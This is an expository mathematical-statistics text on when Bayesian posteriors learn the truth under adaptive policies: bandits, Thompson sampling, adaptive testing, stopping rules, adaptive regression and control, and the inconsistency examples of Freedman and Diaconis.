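Suppose a gambler can play either of two slot machines at each step. Statisticians call such options *arms*, and the problem of choosing among them a *bandit* problem. One arm pays 1 with known probability 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing. The other pays 1 with unknown probability $\theta$, which has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and otherwise pays nothing. The gambler is *myopic*, meaning she always plays the arm with the higher expected payoff at the next step. Both arms start with an expected payoff of 0.5, and she breaks ties in favour of the unknown arm.

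With probability 1/2 her first play fails. Her posterior for $\theta$ is then Beta(1,2), with density $2(1-\theta)$ and mean 1/3. Since 1/3 is less than 0.5, she switches to the known arm. Its payoffs tell her nothing about $\theta$, so her expectation stays at 1/3 and she never returns. Her posterior probability that the unknown arm is better is

$$\int_{1/2}^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac14,$$

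and it stays at 1/4 for ever.

She may also leave later. After $h$ successes in $n$ plays, the posterior mean is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so she leaves the first time failures outnumber successes. This happens almost surely if $\theta \le 1/2$ and, by the standard formula for a random walk, with probability $(1-\theta)/\theta$ if $\theta > 1/2$. For example, if $\theta = 0.7$, she abandons the unknown arm with probability 3/7.

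Averaged over the prior, the probability that she abandons the unknown arm is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The probability that the unknown arm is better and she abandons it is $\ln 2 - 1/2$, or about 0.19. She can give up a better arm for ever, but if she plays the unknown arm for ever, its success rate converges to $\theta$ and it is almost surely the better one. The expected posterior variance of the indicator that the unknown arm is better falls from 0.25 to only about 0.14.

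The unknown arm's payoffs are independent draws from an identifiable model, so an observer who saw infinitely many of them would learn $\theta$. But the myopic gambler's posterior has a positive probability of not converging to $\theta$ whenever $\theta$ is below 1, and the prior gives those values total probability 1. Doob's theorem for independent draws does not apply because it requires an infinite sequence of draws, and her policy may lead her to stop playing the arm.

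### Forcing a return

We can repair the policy by making the gambler play the unknown arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever her posterior, and leaving her myopic at all other steps. She then plays the unknown arm infinitely often. Its successive payoffs are independent with success probability $\theta$, so the posterior is consistent at every $\theta$, just as it is for the coin with any bias.

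The repair adds only 20 forced plays in the first million steps, which lower the expected payoff by at most 10 units in total. A gambler who abandons an arm with success probability 0.7 after one play loses about 200,000 units over the same period.

Learning can still be very slow. If $\theta = 0.3$, the gambler eventually plays the unknown arm only when forced to. After 20 plays her posterior standard deviation is about 0.1, and she needs roughly 2,100 plays to reduce it to 0.01. If all of those were forced, the last would come at about step $2^{2100}$. If $\theta = 0.7$, the forced plays eventually raise her posterior mean above 0.5 for good, and from then on she plays the arm at every step.

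### Which arms a policy learns

Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proves a general version of this contrast. Each of the $k$ arms has its own unknown parameter. Outcomes come from an exponential family, a class that includes success-or-failure outcomes and normal measurements with known variance. The prior density is bounded, and bounded away from zero, on a box of possible parameter vectors.

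If the probabilities with which the policy chooses arm $i$ at each step sum to infinity, the policy plays arm $i$ infinitely often and the posterior for its parameter concentrates on the true value. For the arms whose sums are finite, choose any open interval of values for each parameter. The posterior probability that all these parameters lie in their intervals never falls below some positive number, however long the other arms run. Both statements hold with probability one at each fixed parameter vector, so they need no exceptional set of parameter values.

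The result about neglected arms depends on the assumptions about outcomes and the prior. If an arm always pays exactly $\theta$, a single play reveals $\theta$. If the gambler knows that the success probabilities of two arms sum to 1, playing one of them forever reveals both probabilities. Russo's model excludes the first case because its outcomes are noisy, and the second because its prior is spread over the whole box.

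Du and colleagues likewise assume in their bandit results that the number of plays of every arm grows without bound. The prior's influence then vanishes, but perhaps slowly, because policies that collect high payoffs may play an inferior arm only about $\log n$ times in $n$ steps.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in a 1933 paper, chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. In the two-arm example, a gambler who uses it after an initial failure returns to the unknown arm with probability 1/4 at each step, so she waits four steps on average. The myopic gambler with the same posterior never returns.

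Under Russo's assumptions, the proposition implies consistency. Suppose Thompson sampling played some arm only finitely often. The posterior would then keep at least some fixed positive probability on that arm being the best. Thompson sampling would choose the arm with at least that probability at every step and so play it infinitely often, a contradiction. Therefore it plays every arm infinitely often, and the posterior is consistent.

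Convergence is slow, though, because a policy that has nearly identified the best arm rarely tests the others. When one arm has probability 0.95 of being the best, Thompson sampling plays a different one only about once in 20 steps. Russo shows that the posterior probability of a wrong answer shrinks roughly like $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \psi_i\, d(\theta_i^* \,\|\, \theta_i)$$

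over the parameter vectors at which some other arm is best. Here $\psi_i$ is the share of plays that arm $i$ has received, $\theta_i^*$ is its true parameter, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per play in favour of the true value. Under Thompson sampling the shares of the inferior arms tend to zero, so $D$ does too, and the error falls only like a power of $n$.

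Russo's remedy is top-two Thompson sampling. Half the time it plays the arm that Thompson sampling picks. Otherwise it repeats the draw until a different arm comes up and plays that one. The probability of a wrong answer then falls exponentially, with an exponent at least half the best achievable by any policy. Russo simulated five arms with success probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more plays than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence in an answer, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

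In reinforcement learning, an action can also change the state of the environment and so affect which observations are possible later. The policy still cancels from the posterior, but consistency is harder to prove. Moradipari and colleagues in effect assume it. They suppose that the history under Thompson sampling admits a strongly consistent estimator of the environment, then apply the version of Doob's theorem from the previous section. They explain that, roughly, this assumption can fail only if two environments produce the same distribution of histories.

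However, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth even when different parameter values give different distributions of histories. Suppose arm A pays with probability 0.2 or 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and all four combinations are equally likely. Thompson sampling plays B only when it draws the value 0.2 for A. If A's true value is 0.8, the posterior probability of 0.2 falls exponentially with the number of plays of A, so almost surely B gets only finitely many plays. The gambler learns that A is better but never learns for certain whether B pays with probability 0.4 or 0.6. These two possibilities give different distributions of histories because she plays B with probability 1/2 at the first step.

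Moradipari and colleagues also assume that the best policy in almost every environment visits almost every combination of state and action, which does exclude this example. One way to meet this assumption is to allow only policies that keep a small chance of taking each action, in environments where every state can follow every other.

Their main result bounds the *regret*, the expected payoff lost by not using the best policy from the start. Doob's theorem shows that a quantity in the bound eventually becomes small enough, but doesn't show when. The bound therefore includes an additive constant for the steps before that point, and they warn that this constant may dominate in practice.

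### Tests in which every question is informative

A computerised adaptive test can do without forced exploration, because every question measures the same ability. Under the Rasch model, a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

The *Fisher information* of a question measures how sharply the answer distinguishes nearby abilities. Here it equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the difficulty matches the ability and about 0.045 when they differ by 3. So if they never differ by more than 3, even the worst choice of questions gathers information at about 18% of the best possible rate.

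*Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2015) proves consistency for a more general model of multiple-choice questions. It assumes that the parameters describing the questions lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set. The information in a question is positive and varies continuously with its parameters, so at any given ability it has a positive minimum over the set. After $n$ questions, the total information is therefore at least $n$ times this minimum, however the questions are chosen.

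The rest of the proof uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the true ability. Each answer changes this slope by an amount whose expected value, given the past, is zero. The slope is therefore a martingale with bounded steps, so the slope divided by $n$ tends to zero almost surely. At any other fixed ability, the slope grows in proportion to $n$. The maximum-likelihood estimate, where the slope is zero, therefore converges to the true ability. By the consistent-estimator criterion, the posterior is consistent at almost every ability, for any policy.

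Wang and colleagues also let people revise their answers during the test. A person may know more about their own ability than the record shows, so the probability of their decision to revise need not cancel from the posterior. Their estimator avoids this by treating those decisions as given and using only the probabilities of the answers. It is still strongly consistent, whatever strategy people use to revise.

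Yang, Wei and Chen (2024), in *On the Consistency of Bayesian Adaptive Testing under the Rasch Model*, study the posterior directly. Assuming bounded abilities and difficulties and a positive, bounded prior density, they conclude that the posterior mean and median converge in probability to the true ability under any selection rule. Their proof has a gap because it conditions on the whole list of difficulties and then treats the answers as if that list had been fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the list carries information about the answers, since a harder next question may indicate that the last answer was correct. Wang and colleagues' argument avoids this mistake and supports the same conclusion.

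The bounds on the questions' difficulty matter. Suppose question $j$ has difficulty $2\ln j$. The chance of a correct answer is then about $e^\theta/j^2$ for large $j$. These chances have a finite sum, so the person almost surely answers only finitely many questions correctly, and even an endless test leaves their ability uncertain.

An adaptive test can also go wrong by choosing questions that are informative only over a narrow range of abilities. The two-parameter model replaces $\theta - b$ with $a(\theta - b)$, where $a$ is the question's *discrimination*, and the information becomes $a^2p(1-p)$. A question with $a = 10$ has information 25 if its difficulty matches the ability exactly, but only 0.0045 if the difficulty is off by 1. A policy that picks the question that looks most informative at an early estimate may therefore gain almost no information from it. *Nonlinear sequential designs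 for logistic item response theory models* (2009) shows that choosing the most informative question gives a consistent estimate in the Rasch model, but that in the two-parameter model the maximum-likelihood estimate may be inconsistent without changes to the design.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a policy with one extra action, "stop", after which nothing more is added to the record. If the decision to stop depends only on the record, its probability cancels from the posterior like that of any other action. But stopping leaves a finite record and a final posterior, so the remaining concern is how often that posterior is misleading.

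Suppose a statistician watches a signal $X_t = \theta t + W_t$ over time $t$, where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a sum of independent normal errors. Her prior for $\theta$ is $N(0,1)$. At time $t$, her posterior probability that $\theta$ is positive is $\Phi(X_t/\sqrt{t+1})$. She stops when this probability reaches 0.95 and announces that $\theta$ is positive.

Under her joint distribution, exactly 5% of her announcements are wrong, because her posterior is calibrated and equals 0.95 whenever she stops. If she took separate measurements instead of watching continuously, the posterior could jump past 0.95, and fewer than 5% would be wrong.

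The error rate is different if we fix $\theta$. When $\theta$ is positive, she almost surely stops, and she is always right. When it is negative, every announcement is wrong. Averaged over the negative values with their prior weights, the chance of a false announcement is exactly 1/19. This is the bound from Ville's inequality, which holds with equality here because the path is continuous. If $\theta$ is far below zero, she almost never stops, but as $\theta$ approaches zero from below, the chance of a false announcement tends to 1, because noise alone would eventually carry the signal past the boundary $1.645\sqrt{t+1}$.

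Estimates depend on the stopping rule in a similar way. In Kristensen and Parner's trial, investigator B stops after five measurements if their average exceeds 1. If the true effect is also 1, B's final average exceeds it by a mean of about 0.18 over repeated trials, whereas A's average is unbiased. A and B can still have the same posterior when they have the same data, because the bias is an average over all the data sets that one fixed effect could produce.

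So a regulator who wants to limit false approvals at every possible effect, including those just below zero, cannot rely on a posterior threshold of 0.95 alone.

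## Adaptive regression and control: how much must the inputs vary?

In the bandit and testing examples, each arm or person had a single unknown number. In a regression with several coefficients, even infinitely many observations can determine some combinations of the coefficients but not others. A policy that reacts to earlier results can cause this by itself.

Let $b$ be a vector of $p$ unknown coefficients. At step $i$ the statistician chooses an input vector $x_i$ from the record so far, possibly with independent randomisation, and observes

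$$y_i = x_i'b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $x_i'b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and the errors are independent with distribution $N(0,1)$. Her prior makes the coefficients independent, each with distribution $N(0,1)$.

### The eigenvalue condition

Her rule for choosing inputs cancels from the posterior, so the posterior has the same formula as for fixed inputs. Let $X_n$ be the matrix whose rows are the first $n$ inputs, and let $M_n = X_n'X_n$ be the *information matrix*. The posterior is normal with covariance matrix $(I + M_n)^{-1}$.

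For a vector $a$ of length 1, the information about the combination $a'b$ is

$$a'M_n a = \sum_{i \le n} (a'x_i)^2.$$

Its smallest value over all directions $a$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M_n$, written $\lambda_{\min}$, and its largest value is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. The combination she knows least about has posterior variance $1/(1+\lambda_{\min})$, so the posterior covariance tends to zero exactly when $\lambda_{\min}$ tends to infinity. With one coefficient, this is the earlier condition that the sum of the squared inputs is infinite.

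Sternby (1976), in *On Consistency for the Method of Least Squares Using Martingale Theory*, proves that the covariance vanishes if and only if $\sum (a'x_i)^2$ diverges for every fixed $a \neq 0$, so one can also check each direction separately.

A heating controller shows how feedback can violate this condition. Let $y_t$ be a room's deviation from its target temperature and $u_t$ the adjustment to the heating, with

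$$y_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Suppose that $b = (0.9, 0.5)$ and the controller always sets $u_t = -y_t$. Then $y_{t+1} = 0.4\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. The data depend on $b$ only through the difference $b_1 - b_2 = 0.4$, so the coefficients $(1.4, 1)$ would produce the same data. The temperature keeps fluctuating, but $y_t + u_t$ is always zero, so the data give no information about $b$ in the direction $(1,1)$.

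Now suppose the controller sets $u_t = -(1 + 1/\sqrt t)\,y_t$, so that $y_t + u_t = -y_t/\sqrt t$. Noise keeps disturbing the temperature, so the sum of $(y_t + u_t)^2$ is infinite and $\lambda_{\min}$ tends to infinity. It grows slowly, by only about 1.4 each time the record becomes ten times as long. If the controller used $1/t$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$, the sum would be finite and the uncertainty would never disappear.

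Sternby analyses this kind of feedback and finds that stability affects how much information the data provide. If $b_1 - b_2$ were 1.2, the deviations would grow exponentially, and even the $1/t$ rule would provide unlimited information. An unstable system can thus be easier to learn.

### Bayesian embedding

Let $\hat b_n$ be the posterior mean. Each of its entries is a martingale, so $\hat b_n$ converges almost surely under the joint distribution. Its expected squared distance from $b$ is the expected sum of the posterior variances:

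$$E\,\|b - \hat b_n\|^2 = E\big[\operatorname{trace}\,(I+M_n)^{-1}\big].$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ tends to infinity almost surely, the trace tends to zero. Because the trace is at most $p$, its expected value also tends to zero, so the limit of $\hat b_n$ must be $b$.

The same averaging over the prior as before shows that the posterior is consistent at every $b$ outside a set of prior probability zero. This set also has zero volume because the normal density is positive everywhere.

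The same result holds for ordinary least squares, which uses no prior. When $M_n$ is invertible, the least-squares estimate equals $\hat b_n + M_n^{-1}\hat b_n$, and the second term vanishes as $\lambda_{\min}$ grows. Engineers call this proof method *Bayesian embedding*. They give a fixed but unknown system a fictitious prior so that they can apply martingale theory to an estimator that doesn't use one.

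Sternby introduced the argument for least squares in the 1976 report, which became a journal article in 1977. Sternby also showed that if $\lambda_{\min}$ diverges on only some records, the estimate converges to the truth on those and has probability zero of doing so on the others.

Rootzen and Sternby (1984), in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation*, removed the remaining restrictions on feedback and starting values. They describe their result as convergence "for almost every realization of almost every system". Kumar (1990), in *Convergence Analysis of Self-Tuning Controllers by Bayesian Embedding*, applied the approach to adaptive control.

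Doob's approach is not limited to normal errors, although they make the calculation easy. *Strong Consistency of Bayes Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Hu, 1996) proves consistency for general priors when the error density is strongly unimodal, meaning that its logarithm is concave. Hu presents the result as an application of Doob's theorem.

### Good control without the right coefficients

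When $\lambda_{\min}$ stays bounded, the estimate still converges, but perhaps to a wrong vector $\hat b_\infty$. Rootzen and Sternby show that almost surely

$$\sum_t \big((\hat b_\infty - b)'x_t\big)^2 < \infty.$$

The errors in the coefficients therefore have a vanishing effect on predictions at the inputs that the controller uses.

Some controllers can behave perfectly without ever learning $b$. Suppose the heating controller chooses $u_t$ to make the predicted next deviation zero. With the true coefficients $(0.9, 0.5)$, it would set $u_t = -1.8\,y_t$. The false estimate $(1.8, 1)$ leads to the same rule.

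If heating is costly, however, the best rule balances comfort against cost, and a false estimate can lead to the wrong balance. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study controllers that treat the current estimate as the truth. If such a controller settles on a false estimate that correctly predicts the system's behaviour under the controller's own rule, the actual cost matches the predicted cost. That rule would have the lowest possible cost if the estimate were true, but the true system may allow a lower cost under a rule that the controller never tries.

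False estimates of this kind can therefore make the best achievable cost look too high, but not too low. Campi and Kumar correct for this by adding to the least-squares criterion a small penalty on coefficients with a high optimal cost. The penalty's weight grows without bound, but more slowly than $\log t$, so it doesn't outweigh the data. They prove that the resulting controller achieves the lowest possible long-run cost for all systems outside a set of zero volume.

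### A guarantee for every coefficient vector

Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, proved a result without an exceptional set. Their errors need not be normal or independent. It is enough that each error has mean zero given the past and that its conditional moments of some order above 2 stay bounded. Least squares then converges almost surely to $b$, for every $b$, if

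$$\lambda_{\min} \to \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\log \lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \to 0.$$

The additional condition prevents information in the best-explored direction from growing exponentially faster than information in the worst-explored one. The heating controller with the $1/\sqrt t$ rule violates this condition because $\lambda_{\max}$ grows in proportion to $n$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ grows like $0.6 \ln n$, so $\ln\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ tends to about 1.7 instead of 0. Lai and Wei's theorem therefore does not apply, but Bayesian embedding still gives convergence for almost every $b$.

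Lai and Wei called their condition "in some sense the weakest possible", but it is not necessary in every model. Christopeit and Massmann (2013), in *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning*, give a counterexample from economics. People forecast a quantity such as a price, and their forecast $a_{t-1}$ affects the outcome:

$$y_t = \delta + \beta a_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad a_t = a_{t-1} + \frac{\gamma}{t}(y_t - a_{t-1}),$$

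with $\beta < 1$ and $\gamma > 0$. As the forecasts settle down, the input $a_{t-1}$ varies less and less. When $\gamma(1-\beta) > 1/2$, $\lambda_{\min}$ grows only logarithmically and the ratio tends to a positive constant.

Least squares nevertheless converges to the true $\delta$ and $\beta$. *Strong consistency of the least squares estimator in regression models* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2019) shows that the error in the slope shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$.

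### Inputs that reveal the noise

Even a marginal violation of the growth condition can make least squares fail, as Lai and Wei demonstrated with an example. A straight line is enough to see how this can happen. Let $y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \varepsilon_i$ and start with $x_1 = 0$. Choose each later input by the rule

$$x_{n+1} = \bar x_n + c\,\bar\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\bar x_n$ and $\bar\varepsilon_n$ are the averages of the first $n$ inputs and errors, and $c \neq 0$.

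The error in the least-squares slope is a ratio of two sums, which we can build up one observation at a time:

$$\hat\beta_n - \beta = \frac{\sum_{k<n} \frac{k}{k+1}\,(x_{k+1} - \bar x_k)(\varepsilon_{k+1} - \bar\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k<n} \frac{k}{k+1}\,(x_{k+1} - \bar x_k)^2}.$$

Since $x_{k+1} - \bar x_k = c\,\bar\varepsilon_k$ and $\bar\varepsilon_k$ has variance $1/k$, the denominator grows like $c^2 \ln n$. In the numerator, the products $c\,\bar\varepsilon_k\varepsilon_{k+1}$ largely cancel because each new error is independent of the past. The remaining terms, $-c\,\bar\varepsilon_k^2$, all have the same sign and add up to about $-c\ln n$, so the slope error tends to $-1/c$. If $c = 1$ and the true slope is 2, least squares converges to 1, even though $\lambda_{\min}$ tends to infinity.

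This does not contradict the Bayesian result, because the rule uses $\bar\varepsilon_n = \bar y_n - \alpha - \beta\bar x_n$, which only someone who knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can compute. The inputs in Lai and Wei's example likewise depend on past errors and not just on the observed data.

Such inputs are evidence about the line, like the tosses requested by the assistant who knew the coin's bias. An analyst who knows the rule can compute $\varepsilon_1 = x_2/c$ from the second input, and therefore $\alpha = y_1 - x_2/c$. She can then compute $\varepsilon_2$ from the third input, and hence $\beta$. Her correct posterior therefore puts probability 1 on the true line before she sees a third outcome. The usual regression formula gives a different answer because it ignores this evidence.

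### An exception within the rules

A small change makes the rule legitimate. Suppose the statistician guesses a line $(\alpha_0, \beta_0)$ in advance and chooses

$$x_{n+1} = \bar x_n + c\,(\bar y_n - \alpha_0 - \beta_0 \bar x_n).$$

She can compute this from her record, so the rule cancels from the posterior. Whatever the true line is, $\lambda_{\min}$ tends to infinity, and the posterior is consistent at almost every line. But if her guess is exactly right, the expression in brackets equals $\bar\varepsilon_n$, and the inputs are the same as before. Her posterior then concentrates on a slope that is wrong by $-1/c$.

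The guessed line has prior probability zero, so this failure is compatible with Doob's theorem. Nassiri-Toussi and Ren (1994) report in *On the convergence of least squares estimates in white noise* that researchers had long conjectured that no such exceptional set existed for least squares with normal errors and inputs computed from the observations. They proved that one can exist, and concluded that a conclusive result about a particular system requires analyzing its data directly rather than relying on Bayesian embedding.

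### Accurate limits and inaccurate intervals

The uncertainty given by a consistent posterior can still be wrong at every finite stage. A 95% *credible interval* contains the unknown quantity with posterior probability 0.95. Its *frequentist coverage* at a particular $b$ is the proportion of repeated experiments with that $b$ in which the interval contains the true value.

For independent draws from a regular model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that 95% credible intervals have coverage close to 95% in large samples.

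Du and colleagues prove the first part for adaptive regression with normal errors. If the prior density is continuous and positive at the true $b$, and Lai and Wei's two eigenvalue conditions hold in probability, then the total variation distance between the posterior and

$$N\big(\hat b_n^{\text{LS}},\, M_n^{-1}\big)$$

tends to zero in probability. Here $\hat b_n^{\text{LS}}$ is the least-squares estimate, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

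For bandits, the information matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the numbers of times each arm has been played. In this case, if the prior density is also bounded, the result holds without a limit on $\lambda_{\max}$. It therefore covers policies that play inferior arms only about $\log n$ times, even though these policies violate the growth condition.

The second part, about coverage, can fail. The interval for an arm's mean is its average payoff plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of plays. Its coverage is 95% if the error of the average, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, has a standard normal distribution over repeated experiments. But in an adaptive experiment, $N$ may depend on that error.

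For example, suppose a gambler plays an arm with unknown mean $\mu$ in a first batch of $m$ plays. If the average is more than one standard error below zero, she abandons the arm. Otherwise she plays it so many more times that the first batch hardly affects the final average. If $\mu = 0$, the first average is more than 1.96 standard errors below zero in 2.5% of experiments, and she abandons the arm with a 95% interval that misses zero. She continues in 84.1% of experiments, and 5% of those intervals miss. The coverage is therefore about 93.3%.

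A larger first batch doesn't improve the coverage, because the calculation is the same for every $m$. The posterior still concentrates on $\mu$, but the interval shrinks along with the error, and the coverage stays at 93.3%. If $\mu$ is two standard errors below zero, the coverage is about 96.7%. If $\mu$ is any fixed number other than zero, a large enough first batch makes her decision almost certain in advance, and the coverage returns to 95%.

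Lai and Wei's *stability* condition excludes this problem by requiring the information matrix to become predictable, meaning that its ratio to some non-random sequence of matrices tends to the identity. Under this condition, the standardised error is asymptotically normal and the credible intervals have the correct coverage in the limit. Du and colleagues show that the posterior becomes normal even without stability. In that case, the Bayesian interval and the usual confidence interval can agree and both have the wrong coverage.

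Their simulations show that the two kinds of accuracy can even move in opposite directions. They ran UCB, a policy that plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, on a two-armed bandit for 10,000 steps, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of five pairs of means. The posterior approached its normal approximation fastest when the arms had equal means and more slowly as the difference grew, probably because UCB plays a clearly inferior arm less often.

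Coverage is also least reliable when the means are equal. In another simulation, Du and colleagues used Thompson sampling in two batches of 10,000 plays, with 200,000 repetitions. The allocation of the second batch depended on the results of the first. The 95% credible interval for the difference between the means had close to 95% coverage except when the means were nearly equal, where coverage was too high for some differences and too low for others.

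When the two arms have equal means, the posterior probability that one arm is better remains unpredictable after the first batch, however large that batch is. The split of the second batch is therefore also unpredictable, and it depends on the errors in the first. The credible intervals still have correct coverage on average over a prior that describes how the means arise, because coverage that is too high for some means offsets coverage that is too low for others. This average doesn't apply to an experimenter comparing two nearly identical treatments, and Du and colleagues warn against assuming that these intervals have guaranteed frequentist coverage.

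## Reading "for almost every parameter": exceptions and the choice of prior

The statistician who used a guessed line to choose her inputs could learn almost every line, but not the one she had guessed. Doob's theorem allows exceptions like this as long as their total prior probability is zero. Since the prior determines which sets have probability zero, it also determines how strong the theorem's guarantee is.

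### What a positive density achieves

Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) object in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* that Doob's theorem applies even to the one-point prior described earlier, under which an agent learns nothing.

Miller replies that this only shows the theorem is not very useful with a badly chosen prior. On a finite-dimensional space, or a countable union of such spaces, one can choose a prior density that is positive everywhere. Every set of positive volume then has positive prior probability, so the exceptional set has volume zero. But Miller accepts part of the objection, because the theorem still doesn't show whether any given point is an exception.

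Exceptions can exist even for a coin with a uniform prior. Suppose the parameter $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and equals the coin's probability of heads, except that we swap two values. The coin with $\theta = 0.2$ lands heads with probability 0.5, and the coin with $\theta = 0.5$ lands heads with probability 0.2. Different parameters still give different distributions, so Doob's theorem applies. But if $\theta = 0.2$, about half the tosses land heads and the posterior concentrates near 0.5. The posterior is consistent at every value of $\theta$ except these two.

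David Freedman (1963) pointed out in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* that whether such exceptions matter depends on where the parameter comes from. If the parameter is drawn at random from a known distribution, and the prior is that distribution, Doob's result is "completely satisfactory". A factory whose coins have uniformly distributed parameters will almost surely never make one of the two exceptional coins. But if the parameter is a fixed unknown number and the prior is just a convenient way to calculate estimates, one needs to know for which values the posterior fails to converge to the truth. The value of most interest may have prior probability zero, as a treatment effect of exactly zero does under a smooth prior.

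### Countably many hypotheses

A hypothesis with positive prior probability cannot be an exception if the data determine in the limit whether it is true, by the same argument as for the two coins. A countable list of such hypotheses therefore contains no exceptions.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to countably many theories of how an AI system's actions cause harm. From some unknown stage onwards, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted risk never understates the true risk.

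A statistician who cares about a treatment effect of exactly zero can therefore ensure consistency at that value by giving it positive prior probability. She cannot do this for every real number, because at most countably many can have positive probability.

Some priors avoid these exceptions when there are finitely many possible outcomes. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) studies a die with $k$ sides and priors that put uniformly positive mass on all reasonable subsets of the parameter space. The posteriors concentrate around the observed frequencies, and a bound on the rate holds for every sequence of throws, with no exceptional null sets. Serious failures of consistency begin when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

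### Certainty about the wrong coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, writes down the number of tosses, and repeats this endlessly. Each count is $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. Call this distribution $P_0$.

An observer sees only the counts. She gives prior probability 1/2 to $Q$, the distribution of the counts for a coin with heads probability 0.7. She divides the other half among $P_1, P_2, \dots$ with weights proportional to $e^{-4^k}$, where $P_k$ is $P_0$ conditional on the count being at most $k$. The total variation distance between $P_k$ and $P_0$ is $2^{-k}$, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

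Suppose the first 100 counts sum to 200 and the largest is 7. The data rule out $P_1$ to $P_6$. The likelihood of $Q$ is about $e^{17.4}$ times smaller than that of $P_0$, while the remaining $P_k$ fit slightly better than $P_0$. But the remaining $P_k$ have a total prior probability below $e^{-16{,}000}$, so nearly all the posterior probability is on $Q$.

More data do not help. After $n$ counts, the largest is usually close to $\log_2 n$, so the prior probability of the surviving $P_k$ is roughly $e^{-n^2}$. The likelihood of $Q$ relative to that $P_k$ shrinks only like $e^{-0.174n}$. The posterior probability of $Q$ therefore tends to 1 almost surely, and the observer becomes certain that a fair coin has heads probability 0.7.

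If she gives $P_k$ a weight proportional to $2^{-k}$ instead, the posterior odds after the same 100 counts are about a million to 1 in favour of the surviving $P_k$ over $Q$. As $n$ grows, only $P_k$ with larger and larger $k$ survive, and the posterior converges to $P_0$. The two priors give positive probability to the same hypotheses and differ only in their weights.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2017) describes Freedman's 1963 counterexample, which has a similar structure. The data are positive integers. The prior gives positive probability to a sequence of distributions approaching the truth and to another sequence approaching some false distribution $Q$. If the weights on the first sequence shrink fast enough, the posterior concentrates around $Q$. As in the coin example, larger weights far along the first sequence can restore consistency.

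### Almost every pair fails

One objection to the 1963 example was that building such a prior requires knowing the truth. Freedman answered it in 1965 by considering all pairs of a true distribution on the positive integers and a prior on such distributions. He showed that the pairs for which the posterior is consistent form a *meagre* set, which is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that contains none of the set's points.

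To construct priors that fail, the proof first approximates any given prior by one on finitely many distributions, each of which gives probability zero to some integer, perhaps a very large one. We then add a tiny probability on a distribution $Q$ that allows every integer. If the truth also allows every integer, each forbidden integer eventually turns up and rules out the distributions that forbid it. After finitely many observations, $Q$ has posterior probability exactly 1, even if $Q$ is not the true distribution.

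At any fixed stage, a small change to the truth or the prior changes the posterior's average behaviour only slightly. So the posterior also goes wrong at that stage for every pair in an open set around each of these examples. Applying this to a countable list of distributions $Q$ gives Freedman's conclusion that, for all pairs outside a meagre set, the expected posterior probability of every non-empty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. The posterior therefore keeps moving from one part of the space to another.

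Freedman's result is compatible with Doob's theorem because a meagre set can have probability 1. For example, the binary sequences in which the long-run fraction of ones is 1/2 form a meagre set, but a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Philosophers have used this contrast to criticise Bayesian confidence. In Kleijn's view, Freedman's result justifies only the conclusion that a statistician who wants consistency at a particular truth needs a further condition on the prior.

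Adding prior probability at a single point makes the posterior consistent at that point but can make it inconsistent elsewhere. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, study *tail-free* priors for distributions on the integers. Roughly, such a prior chooses independently what share of the remaining probability each successive integer receives. A tail-free prior gives a consistent posterior, but a mixture of a tail-free prior and a point mass may not. Each part's share of the mixture's posterior depends on how much probability that part assigned to the data. If the tail-free part assigned too little, the point mass keeps a share of the posterior even though it is not at the true distribution.

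### Estimating a centre

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gave "fairly natural" examples of inconsistency, which a working statistician might find harder to dismiss as artificial than Freedman's earlier ones. In these examples, the statistician estimates a location without assuming a particular error distribution. Diaconis and Freedman found that even the Dirichlet process, the most common prior for an unknown distribution, can give inconsistent estimates "if used too aggressively".

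A simple case shows how this can happen. Each observation is $\theta$ plus an error whose distribution is unknown but symmetric around zero. Under a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process prior, the size of each new error either repeats an earlier size or is a fresh draw from a fixed *base distribution*, and its sign is random. If the true errors have a continuous distribution, their sizes never repeat. In the long run, the posterior therefore weights each candidate for $\theta$ as if the errors came from the base distribution, whatever their true distribution is.

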